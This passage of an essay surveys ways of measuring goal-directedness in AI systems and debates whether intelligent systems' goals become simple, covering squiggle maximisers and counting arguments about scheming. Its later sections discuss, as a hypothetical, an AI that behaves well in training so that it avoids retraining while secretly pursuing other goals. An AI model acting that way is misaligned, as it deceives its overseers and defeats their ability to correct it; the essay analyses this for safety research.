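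Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description, "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating", is about as short as the goal, "keep the room close to the setting". The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the opposite extreme from the stone. A mechanical description of the network is an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words and predicts a lot. The network plays well even without the search through future positions that AlphaGo normally adds. So by Dennett's standard, a system that only reacts can have a goal, whether or not it represents that goal internally.

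### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the two stances into competing hypotheses. A *device* is a rule that goes straight from inputs to outputs. An *agent* has a goal and usually takes the best action for it, with some rate of mistakes. Each hypothesis gives a probability to the actions we observe, and if we start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid y) = \frac{M_g(y)}{M_g(y) + M_d(y)}.$$

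Here $y$ is the sequence of actions, $M_g(y)$ is the average probability that the agents under consideration give it, and $M_d(y)$ is the average for the devices.

They tested this on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, moving a marker along paths they chose. A device could respond to the kind of square in front of it and to its last move, which allows more than $10^{14}$ rules. An agent had one of the four balloons as its goal. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

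| Path | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| At random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | Agent, if agents may change goals | 700 trillion to 1 |

The last result depends on allowing agents to change goals. If each agent must keep one goal throughout, the odds favor the device explanation by about a trillion to 1, so Orseau and colleagues let the goal change at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$. There can then be strong evidence that a system pursues goals, as premise 3 requires, even if it replaces one goal with another, contrary to premise 4.

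The result also depends on the observer's list of hypotheses. A marker that turns whenever it meets a wall counts as a device, even though it seems to be trying to avoid walls, because that goal wasn't on the list and a simple device rule accounts for the path. If the list of devices includes every computable rule, weighted by Kolmogorov complexity, one of those rules is "plan the best route to the balloon". The agent explanation can then beat the device explanation by only a limited amount, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising rules that take a long time to compute, or using the observer's own knowledge and computing limits. They accept that the answer is a subjective probability.

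### Comparing a goal with guesswork

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, dropped the list of devices. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, is how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbf{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right].$$

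The system's actual policy is $\pi$. The sum covers its decisions $D$, each with $|D|$ options, and $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available for that decision. For each average utility a system could achieve, the model policies $\pi'$ include the most random policy that achieves it, so the only assumption about the system is how well it performs. A system that performs poorly can therefore still count as pursuing a goal.

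In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model policy also does so 80% of the time, and with natural logarithms the score is

$$0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19.$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores the maximum, $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), and one that moves at random scores zero. Multiplying every utility by the same number or adding a constant to all of them does not change the score, though it does change some of the measures of optimisation power. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its movements are just as predictable from the cheese's location.

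If we don't know the utility function, we take the highest score over a set of candidates. For the mouse there are effectively three, since it can prefer cheese, prefer no cheese or not care. In larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it to improve the predictions. This search can miss the best function, so it gives only a lower bound on the highest score. The candidates must also depend on something other than the system's own actions, because any behaviour maximises some utility function defined only over those actions. We would therefore learn very little from measuring how far a language model is directed towards the text it outputs.

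MEG also doesn't reliably distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through an intermediate result, it scores at least as high for the intermediate result as for the outcome. Suppose the warehouse robot loads vans, and customers get their parcels only if the vans are loaded. The robot must then score at least as high for loaded vans as for customers getting parcels. This helps an observer who can't track the parcels to people's homes, but it also means that a high score for loaded vans doesn't tell us what the robot would do if the vans broke down.

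"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), on a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent walks beside a cliff towards a goal while wind sometimes pushes it off course. An agent that acted optimally for a goal one square long scored 37.8 for its own reward function. Agents that acted optimally for goals of two, three and four squares scored lower, at 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9, because reaching a goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it when many policies would do so.

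The best utility function the search found scored between 32 and 36 throughout. With a larger goal, the agent went to the nearest squares, so its behaviour fitted a narrower goal than its reward function described. An observer who knew only the behaviour would have inferred the narrower goal. With the one-square goal, the search found only 34.3, although the true reward function gives 37.8, so the lower bound can be below the true maximum in practice.

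Mistakes also affect the score. When an agent in the same grid moved at random a tenth of the time, its score for the environment's reward was only 2.4. This is probably because MEG's model policies make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, whereas a random step beside a cliff is as likely to be disastrous as harmless.

### How many rewards a policy suits

Instead of testing particular goals, Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask whether a policy is the kind that would come from pursuing some goal or other. They compare ways of generating policies. One picks a policy at random. Another picks a reward function at random and takes a policy that is nearly optimal for it. Goal-directedness is then

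$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random reward})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random policy})}.$$

If there are 1,000 possible policies and the second method produces this policy 1% of the time, $G$ is $0.01/0.001$, or 10. In practice nobody can go through every reward function, so Xu and Rivera generate equal numbers of policies by each method and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that a policy came from a reward function, the estimate of $G$ is $0.9/0.1$, or 9.

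They did this for 10,000 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states and four actions. The best clue to whether a policy was made for a reward was whether it stayed where it was, followed by how many other states it could reach from the ones it visited. Policies made for a reward tended to keep moving and to have more states within reach.

A third way of generating policies uses *sparse* reward functions, which give a reward in only a few situations. Xu and Rivera treat sparsity as a form of simplicity, because a sparse function takes less work to specify. This version of $G$ can't serve as evidence for premise 5, because it already gives higher goal-directedness scores to policies that suit simple goals.

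Their experiment on language models is harder to interpret. They trained copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, grading some copies on every *token* (a word or piece of a word) and others on only one or ten random tokens in each text. A classifier that read the models' internal activity distinguished the two kinds, even for models trained on a different set of problems. It scored the ten-token models between the one-token and every-token models. But all these models learned to predict the same kind of text, and grading fewer tokens is only loosely similar to rewarding a distant outcome, so the classifier may have detected a trace of the training method unrelated to goals.

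### Ability and the use of ability

The measures so far can't distinguish a system that isn't trying from one that is trying and failing. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{best attainable score} - \text{random score}},$$

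where the best attainable score is what the system would get if it made full use of the abilities it has. With a random score of 2, a best attainable score of 10 and an actual score of 6, goal-directedness is $4/8$, or 0.5. If a weaker system also scores 6 but could not have done better, its goal-directedness is 1.

The definitions of intelligence do not distinguish a system working at its limit from one with a large reserve of ability, which it might use if its instructions changed. Legg and Hutter would credit both systems with the same reward in this environment, and Yudkowsky would credit both with the same optimisation power if they brought about the same outcome.

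Everitt and colleagues find the best attainable score by using tasks that divide into parts. In a simulated world of blocks, a model is given three, four or five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. For a block 8 cm tall that is 0.8 cm, and averaging 16 readings reduces it to 0.2 cm. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. A simulation then applies the errors from that test to the blocks in the tower task, picks the two that seem tallest, and repeats this 10,000 times. The average result shows how well the model would do if it measured as carefully as it can.

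In another task, the model knows the heights and must divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it must also build the towers, but a fifth of its actions change at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupt it. The last task combines the earlier ones. Everitt and colleagues ran each of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task for each number of blocks.

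No model clearly reached a goal-directedness of 1 on the tallest-tower task or the combined task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the shortfall could be due to chance. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably take more readings, but did not. Its highest reading was 11.32 cm, although no block was taller than 10 cm, and it did not build the best towers. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan them, so their goal-directedness was lower.

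The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a lasting trait. Encouragement changed the score only somewhat. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when its instructions included "really go for it" and shorter ones when they included "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". The effect was clearest with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below what its measuring ability allowed.

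Worse performance in long conversations doesn't explain most of the shortfall. Everitt and colleagues checked this by leading the Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time in a single conversation, and the models generally did better than when they organised the work themselves. Another possible explanation is that developers had trained the models to keep answers short. If so, a low score could mean that a model was balancing the goal in the prompt against another one, not that it lacked goals. The method measures only pursuit of the goal that the user supplies. It also relies on models doing their best on the separate tests. A model that was careless there too would seem less able than it is, and so more goal-directed.

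The models tested were from early 2025, and the researchers left out reasoning models because they kept making up the environment's replies. The scores are therefore a poor guide to current systems, though the method could be used on them.

### Looking inside the network

A system might also fail because it is mistaken about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to allow for this by reading a model's picture of the world from its internal activity. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on grids 7 to 15 squares wide, with the whole grid shown in the prompt.

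Arghal and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to predict what was in each square using only the model's internal activity. It was right about 70% of the time. It usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position but was poor at finding walls. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal for the map reconstructed by the probe. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, about 58% were optimal for this map, so the researchers attribute many failures to an inaccurate internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

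That inference needs a comparison with chance. On an open grid, two of the four moves often lead closer to the goal, so a wrong move will often look right on an inaccurate map. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed map did, with an average of about 87% of moves optimal. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced a vague representation to a single location. When they allowed several likely locations, the reconstructed map accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did, although this also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

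A second probe tested for plans by predicting the model's upcoming moves. Using activity from after the model had reasoned but before it answered, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Using activity from before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

These results suggest that the model represents the goal's location and some of its own upcoming moves. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's conditions for an internally represented goal also require the system to use such representations to choose its actions. To test that, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing the activity in one layer, at the positions the probes had read, did not affect the model's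 moves. Only replacing it in all layers at once affected them, and only at the text of the grid itself or just before the answer. It is still unclear whether the model chooses its moves using the information that the probes read.

In the behavioural tests, the model showed a goal that nobody had assigned. When a grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short, it took the one with the key about two thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

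### Whether any measure can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure is objective. Some of their objections concern the formula for MEG. They say it can't distinguish a mouse wandering at random from one pursuing cheese if there is no cheese in the corridor, because every path is then equally good. They make the same point about a stone that "craves" cheese but can't move, and a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns.

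The formula handles these cases better than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. If nothing the mouse does affects its expected utility, the only model policy is the random one, and the score is always zero. They note that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. But MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal, and the mouse's behaviour in a corridor without cheese provides none.

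Their objection about precision is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat now or to claim the cheese for later. Each of these is a different goal, and someone has to choose which to test. The mathematics also gets much harder when a second mouse arrives. If the second mouse turns away from the cheese, the first has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and each mouse's best move depends on its guess about the other's guess.

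Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that examining a system's internals can reveal its goal. They argue that different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, and that a mouse may reach cheese while representing only "something yellow". They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but a classifier given the networks' weights did no better than chance at telling which task each had learned. This is weak evidence about goals, since the tasks consisted of sorting points into two groups, and they acknowledge that the failure may be due to the classifier.

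The best reply is that a measure can depend on our choices and still be useful. A train's speed depends on what we measure it against, but once we choose a reference point, everyone will agree on when the train arrives. Similarly, once we fix the candidate goals and the outcomes to watch, a prediction about what a system will do next is right or wrong for every observer. Rajcic and Søgaard largely accept this. They ask researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings, but they don't call the measures misguided. They also recommend observing how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations with several agents.

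Their objection does count against reading premise 3 as saying that a system either has or lacks some hidden property. If having a goal means that a goal predicts the system's behaviour well, the premise is incomplete until its defender specifies which goals and outcomes to consider.

### From the measured days to a new one

In this example, the warehouse robot again handles ten parcels a day according to their colour, but a separate test has shown that it can read addresses. A parcel is mismatched if it is blue and for the north door, or red and for another door. The score in Everitt and colleagues' formula is here the number of parcels the robot handles correctly by address, so random choice averages five.

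| Measure | No mismatched parcels, as in training | Five of ten mismatched | All ten mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG for colour | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| MEG for address | 6.9 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Everitt and colleagues' measure, for address | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In training, the robot gets the highest possible score for both goals. A company that measured only the robot's pursuit of correct addresses would find it fully goal-directed and have no warning of how it behaves later. On the day when every parcel is mismatched, the robot gets every address wrong, but MEG for address returns to its maximum because consistent failure is as predictable as consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues mention that giving results worse than chance a minus sign would fix this. They also warn that MEG describes a system only in the situations where someone measured it.

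Orseau and colleagues' method has the same limit. Training days don't change the odds between colour and address, just as they didn't for AIXI's two guesses about the parcels. If the odds start equal and we assume the robot makes mistakes 1% of the time, the first blue parcel it leaves behind changes the odds to 99 to 1 for colour. Xu and Rivera's formula requires the robot's complete policy, including what it would do with a blue parcel, so we can't apply the formula using the training records alone.

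Looking inside the robot doesn't necessarily help either. A probe trained to detect "parcels the robot wants" could be detecting colour or address, since both give the same answers on training days. To tell which, the company would have to change one without the other, either by painting a parcel or by altering the robot's internal representation of its colour. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring goal-directedness under such interventions, to distinguish goals that still predict behaviour from those that fit by coincidence. But the company can vary only the features it thinks of. If parcels for the north door were also heavier than the rest, a robot that had learned to go by weight would still deliver one after it was painted, and would appear to be following the address.

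## Why an intelligent system's goal might be simple

Premise 5 is that a highly intelligent system's goal is simple. In 2024 Ngo wrote out an argument for this premise, reconstructing what he took to be Yudkowsky's reasoning. He didn't endorse the argument or claim that Yudkowsky would. Its conclusion is that AI systems will tend to become *squiggle maximisers* as they become more intelligent. A squiggle maximiser is a hypothetical AI that fills the universe with some small pattern of no value to humans, such as molecules of a certain shape. Yudkowsky earlier called it a "paperclip maximiser", which made many people imagine an AI told to make paperclips for a factory. He says he meant an AI that came out of training with the goal of making tiny molecules that happened to be shaped like paperclips. In Ngo's argument, a goal is something the system represents and acts on.

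### From compression to squiggles

Ngo starts by claiming that intelligence, which he describes as the ability to find patterns in the world and use them, requires compression. Someone who recognises a cat in a photograph can remember "cat" and a few details, and forget the individual pixels. Hutter, who defined AIXI, also set up a prize for compressing text. Ngo thinks the success of language models vindicates him, because a system that predicts text well can also compress it. If a model gives the next word a probability of 1/4, a compression program can store that word in about 2 bits, but at a probability of 1/1,024 it needs about 10. Ngo argues that superintelligent systems will have highly compressed representations, whatever method produces them.

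He then asks which goals are simplest to represent. One property that makes a goal simple is that it is *decomposable*, meaning that an agent can score parts of the world separately and add up the scores:

$$U(w) = \sum_i v(w_i),$$

where $w$ is the state of the whole world, $w_i$ is the state of one small region and $v$ is the score for a region. The agent only has to represent $v$ and the instruction to add. A goal that depends on how the regions combine can be far more complicated. If each of 100 regions either contains some pattern or doesn't, there are $2^{100}$ arrangements, and an arbitrary goal could rank every one of them separately. Smaller regions leave less for $v$ to describe, which is how Ngo arrives at molecules. Nobody can measure the amount of freedom or justice in a cubic nanometre.

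The other property is breadth. The goal "as many squiggles as possible in this room" has to include a description of the room. Without that restriction, the goal is shorter and covers the universe.

One commenter objected that compression doesn't favour small things. In networks that recognise images, deeper layers represent increasingly complex things that cover more of the picture, such as a dog. Ngo answered that the representation of a dog isn't simple, because it includes the representations it relies on, such as those of fur and noses. That is a reasonable way to use the word "simple", but it doesn't answer the objection. Compression favours whichever concepts help with prediction, and many of those will be large because many of the world's patterns are.

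The last step is that AI systems' goals will move towards the simplest ones. Developers would presumably try to prevent this by rewarding the behaviour they want, so Ngo's argument relies on the AI being a *schemer*, researchers' term for an AI that behaves well in training for strategic reasons. Suppose the warehouse robot wants to stack red parcels to the ceiling but knows that the company will retrain it if it shows this. For now, it delivers every parcel to the right address, including the blue ones. It gets the same score as a robot that cares about addresses, so rewarding high scores doesn't favour either goal. Any other tendency in training, such as a bias towards short descriptions, can then determine what the goal becomes.

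Ngo also points to a human parallel. Some hedonic utilitarians, who think only pleasure is good in itself, conclude that the best universe would be full of matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. He finds it somewhat worrying that sympathy for hedonic utilitarianism seems to correlate with intelligence. Commenters replied that few philosophers hold the view, and that its supporters still listen to complicated music and raise families. The parallel is weak evidence about AI because it concerns a theory that people profess more than the goals they live by.

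### Speed and systematicity

One of Ngo's own objections, raised in a follow-up post, is that heavily compressed knowledge is slow to use. In principle, someone could deduce all of chemistry from the Standard Model, the physics of elementary particles, but nobody could work that way in a laboratory. People and language models therefore also memorise a huge number of facts. In a warehouse with 1,000 shelves, a robot with a floor plan can work out any of the 999,000 routes from one shelf to another. Storing the routes it uses every day still saves time, but the robot then needs memory for both the plan and the routes.

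Ngo replaced compression with *systematicity* because a compressed theory can increase the amount an agent stores. An agent's representations are systematic to the extent that they form a hierarchy in which the agent could rederive the lower ones from simple ones at the top. In his example, a park ranger who learns the theory of evolution still remembers all the facts about the park's animals, but can now organise them under ideas such as kin altruism and better predict how a newly arrived species will behave. Ngo compares a simple mind to a company with few employees, and a systematic mind to a company with few competing power blocs. He says nobody can yet rigorously justify the claim that intelligence makes representations more systematic.

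This revision makes it harder to conclude that an AI would pursue squiggles. A mind with simple principles at the top of its hierarchy can hold any amount of detail below them, just as a company with a single power bloc can sell thousands of products, and its goals could concern that detail. Ngo gives two reasons to think that goals would become systematic as well. He doubts that goals and beliefs are sharply distinct, since having X as a goal is much like believing that X would be good. He also argues that an agent with many conflicting goals needs a way to resolve the conflicts, especially if it pursues those goals hard enough to reach cases that its concepts don't cover. If it decides each case arbitrarily, it accumulates endless exceptions, whereas a unifying principle keeps its goals manageable.

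Moral philosophers face the same choice when a thought experiment shows that their theory implies something strange. Some add an exception to the theory, and others accept the strange conclusion. Those who add exceptions don't seem any less intelligent, so the pressure towards a single principle can't be overwhelming.

Ngo thinks either developers or the AI itself could stop its goals from drifting towards simplicity. Developers might do this with better tools for training and inspecting AI, though he wouldn't rely on that. The AI might do it because an agent that cares about something has a reason not to start caring about something else. It might even give up some intelligence to keep its goals as they are. Ngo finds this second possibility more promising because it applies however intelligent the AI becomes.

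It also shows a tension between premises 4 and 5. If systems are good at preserving their goals, they are more likely to pursue the same goal outside their training, as premise 4 requires, but a goal that starts out complicated will stay complicated. If goals become simpler as a system learns, the system doesn't keep the goal it had in training. Both premises can hold only if the goal becomes simple early and then stops changing.

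### Even numbers and the edge of the earth

The commenter sunwillrise argued that Ngo had confused a shorter description of a goal with a simpler goal. A basic AI might have the goal of choosing 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10. If it becomes more intelligent and learns the concept of evenness, it could represent its goal as choosing an even number. The new description is shorter, but the AI still accepts the same five numbers. According to sunwillrise, the shorter description reflects a change in the AI's ontology, or set of concepts, and not in what it wants.

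This is clearly right as long as the AI only sees the numbers 1 to 10. But suppose someone offers it 12. The original list excludes 12 and the concept of evenness includes it, so an AI that has replaced the list with the concept will accept a number it would have refused before. Redescribing a goal can therefore change it in situations where the two descriptions disagree. The change makes the goal broader, as Ngo's argument predicts, but it doesn't turn an interest in even numbers into an interest in squiggles.

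Ngo replied with an example of a goal that is hard to keep when an agent's ontology changes. Someone who believes that the earth is flat might want to reach its edge. After learning the truth, they could represent that goal exactly only by imagining a world with different physics, faked photographs from space and a vast conspiracy. It would be more natural to change the goal to something simple in the new ontology, such as going into space or reaching one of the poles. Ngo thinks the same thing happens less dramatically with concepts that turn out to be messy. Air is about 78% nitrogen, 21% oxygen and 0.93% argon, but someone who cares about air has to decide whether a gas with slightly different proportions still counts. They may find it easier to care about gases in general, until they discover that "gas" is also a messy concept.

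Sunwillrise accepted that several old goals could become the same new one, but still expected a goal to change very little when the agent translated it back into its old concepts. That seems too confident in the flat-earth example, because going into space and reaching the North Pole are quite different projects. Ngo's reply shows that learning can force a goal to change, and that an agent will probably avoid very awkward replacements. It gives less reason to think the agent will keep changing its goal until it reaches the simplest one of all, because a former flat-earther who now wants to go into space has a goal that makes sense, and the example gives them no reason to change it again.

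Another commenter, rif a. sauros, pointed out that more intelligent animals seem to have more complex goals. A dog wants more complicated things than a single-celled paramecium, and a person wants more complicated things than a dog. The mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people can't understand. Greater intelligence may compress any particular idea, but it also brings new ideas, and some of them become goals. Ngo could answer that these complex goals are mostly means to simpler ends, such as understanding or status. The comparison between species still counts against his conclusion, though evolution shaped animals' goals and may not resemble the way training shapes an AI's.

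### Ten bits for squiggles, ten bits for what the user meant

We can make the dependence on an ontology exact with *conditional* Kolmogorov complexity, which Chollet also uses in his formula. Let $W$ be everything the system knows about the world, and let $K(g \mid W)$ be the complexity of the goal $g$ given $W$. Apart from a small correction,

$$K(g) \le K(W) + K(g \mid W).$$

Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe a goal from scratch, but the system's world model already contains a concept of that goal, along with 1,023 other concepts. The system can then specify the goal by its position in a list of 1,024 concepts, which takes 10 bits. The full description is stored in the world model, which the system needs for making predictions whether or not it has this goal.

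A rich world model gives many goals short descriptions. If the list includes "what the user meant", a system can specify that goal in 10 bits, the same number it needs for squiggles. A capable assistant will almost certainly have this concept, because it has to work out what people mean in order to help them. A particular squiggle might not be on the list, and the system would then have to describe it in full. For a molecule with 20 atoms, each of which could be any of four elements, specifying the elements alone takes 40 bits. A bias towards short descriptions therefore doesn't show that a system will pursue squiggles rather than a goal the developers would like.

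Learning more can even lengthen the description of a goal. If the world model grows from 1,024 concepts to about a million, an entry in the list takes 20 bits instead of 10. The system could use shorter codes for some concepts, but only by using longer ones for others. Anyone making the argument would then have to explain why squiggles get a short code.

Ngo's point about air suggests one reason "what the user meant" might take more bits to specify than this. People are often confused about what they want, or want two incompatible things, and a system that pursues what they meant needs some answer in those cases. A model that predicts people well contains much of the relevant information, but it can't contain an opinion that the user never had. The system would need extra bits to settle such cases, just as it would to decide what counts as air. Squiggles would also need extra bits if their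 definition is at all vague.

### Yudkowsky's own view of squiggles

In the comments on Ngo's first post, Yudkowsky said that his case depends on the result having no value, even from a very broad-minded point of view, and not on squiggles being small or simple. An AI that built giant mechanical clocks would be just as good an example.

He does expect small things to be more likely than chance would suggest, but for a different reason from Ngo's. If an AI scores one point for each thing it makes, it can score the most by making each thing as small as possible while ensuring it still counts. He compares this to people buying cookies for a dollar each rather than a hundred thousand dollars, so that they have money left for other things. This reasoning is about satisfying a goal with the fewest resources, so it applies even if the goal takes a thousand pages to describe. An AI with very elaborate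 standards for what counts as a clock would still have a reason to build the smallest clocks that met them.

Ngo asked how likely a misaligned superintelligence was to care mainly about small molecular squiggles. Yudkowsky said he had never considered the question and guessed one in four, adding that this could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100. He also said he would not be shocked if AIs' goals turned out to be far more complicated than human ones. Training might produce preferences much faster than evolution and human learning do, and an AI might keep many of them when it reflected on what it wanted, though he thought it much less likely that the AI would keep them. Alternatively, its first attempts at reflection might introduce a lot of detailed noise that then became permanent. Yudkowsky, who made squiggle maximisation famous, therefore treats it as a guess about one form that misaligned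 goals might take.

### Counting the goals that fit

Other arguments, mostly from the debate about scheming, concern which goals training is likely to produce. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* discusses the *counting argument* that training is likely to produce a schemer because schemers can have so many different goals. A schemer behaves well in training to get what it wants later, so it can score well with almost any goal, while a non-schemer needs a fairly specific one.

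Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. Most functions that fit a network's training data perfectly give wrong answers on everything else, so by the same reasoning, networks should memorise their training examples and learn nothing general. They illustrate this with a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on 992 problems. The number of functions that get all 992 right is

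$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000 - 992} \approx 2.75 \times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}.$$

The share of these that are right even half the time on other problems is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate. But the network learned to add numbers it hadn't seen.

Networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new examples. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but no better than chance on the test. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5% on the test, although the training process passed close to many of the bad networks on the way.

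Carlsmith defended a more modest version of the counting argument. Suppose all we know about Bob is that he ate at a restaurant in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. We can sensibly guess that he ate Chinese food. Learning that he went golfing last week, although the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, shouldn't change that guess much. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks the discovery that networks don't memorise shouldn't make us confident that they won't scheme, unless we can say what kind of solution training prefers and show that scheming isn't of that kind.

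### Why simple functions win

The usual explanation for why networks don't memorise is that training is biased towards simple functions. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, answered the parody by pointing out that it counts functions when it should count settings of the network's parameters, which are what training adjusts. Many settings can compute the same function. Imagine a network as a memory of 30 bits. A function that needs only 10 of them leaves 20 free, so $2^{20}$, or about a million, settings compute it. A function that needs 20 bits leaves 10 free, so only 1,024 settings compute it. If we count settings, the simpler function is about 1,000 times more likely, so a careful counting argument predicts that networks will generalise.

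Something similar seems to happen in real networks, although they don't have separate free bits. Simple functions tend to occupy large regions of the space of possible parameter settings, where small changes hardly affect performance. Training finds large regions more easily than small ones. In the addition example, a program that memorised the 992 sums without using addition would need about 14,000 bits for the answers alone, whereas the rule for addition takes a few hundred.

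Training is also more repeatable than one might expect. Draxler and colleagues showed in 2018 that a path of settings that all perform well often connects the results of separate training runs. Moschella and colleagues found in 2022 that separately trained networks can learn representations so similar that one network can use another's without further training. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their book that an AI's preferences might be chaotic enough to come out differently each time someone trained it. The two studies' results make wildly different outcomes less likely in ordinary tasks, though neither study measured goals.

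Belrose and Pope describe a bias towards *low-frequency* functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. This is a somewhat different kind of simplicity from low Kolmogorov complexity. The rule "answer yes if the number of ones in this string is odd" takes one line of code, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low, but it is about as high-frequency as a function can be, because its answer flips whenever a single bit changes. Belrose and Pope argue that the bias disfavours scheming, because a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that nobody can stop it. Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what it means and how training is supposed to select for it.

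### A simple function need not have a simple goal

Even if training always found the shortest function that fits the data, that function wouldn't necessarily have a short goal. A goal is only one part of a system, and some systems have no goal. The table gives invented description lengths, in bits, for three warehouse robots that score equally well in training.

| Robot | Reflexes or planning | Goal | Deciding when to behave well | Total |
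|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns left whenever its camera detects red | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Plans deliveries and wants parcels at their addresses | 900 | 20 | 0 | 920 |
| Plans deliveries and secretly wants squiggles | 900 | 10 | 60 | 970 |

The schemer has the simplest goal of the robots but the longest description, because its goal is 10 bits shorter than the honest planner's but it needs 60 extra bits to work out when to behave well. A bias towards short functions would favour the robot that just turns left, at least until the company made the work too varied for reflexes. It would then favour the honest planner. Carlsmith similarly considers simplicity a weak argument for scheming in real systems, mainly because the extra thinking that scheming requires seems to him to matter more than the simpler goal it allows.

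Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, argues in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay that the extra thinking counts for little in this comparison. The question is what a powerful AI would want, not whether training can produce one, so he assumes that the AI can already plan ahead and deceive. In the table, the 60 bits would then belong under planning for both robots, and the schemer would be 10 bits shorter than the honest planner. Ten bits is almost nothing in a network with billions of parameters. But if training halved a system's probability for every extra bit, as AIXI's prior does for environments, a 10-bit advantage would make the schemer 1,024 times more likely. If training favours simplicity only loosely, other influences on the result could outweigh the advantage. Nobody has measured training's bias towards simplicity precisely enough to tell which is the case.

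Byrnes allows that scheming also takes time, since a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling. A training method that rewards speed would penalize a schemer for this extra time whenever it acted. He thinks this evidence against scheming might be tiny, but it remains even if the system can already deceive.

Belrose and Pope object that simplicity arguments would also wrongly predict that training produces networks that learn nothing general. A network could memorise its training data and give the same answer to everything else, and a constant answer is as simple as a function can be. Carlsmith replied that fitting the training data and then switching to a completely different function doesn't seem simple. He is right if we measure the whole function, because a network that switches has to store the training answers and when to stop using them. But the same standard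 applies to schemers and to Ngo's squiggle maximisers, so a short goal is an advantage only if it doesn't make the rest of the system longer.

### Random goals are rarely simple

Byrnes describes the counting argument and the simplicity argument as equivalent. A list of possible goals starting with "the goal is aardvark" and "the goal is abacus" would be very long, but only a few of those goals would amount to being helpful. In terms of simplicity, "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness", and a program with only the shorter string would read its goal from whatever random bits came next in memory.

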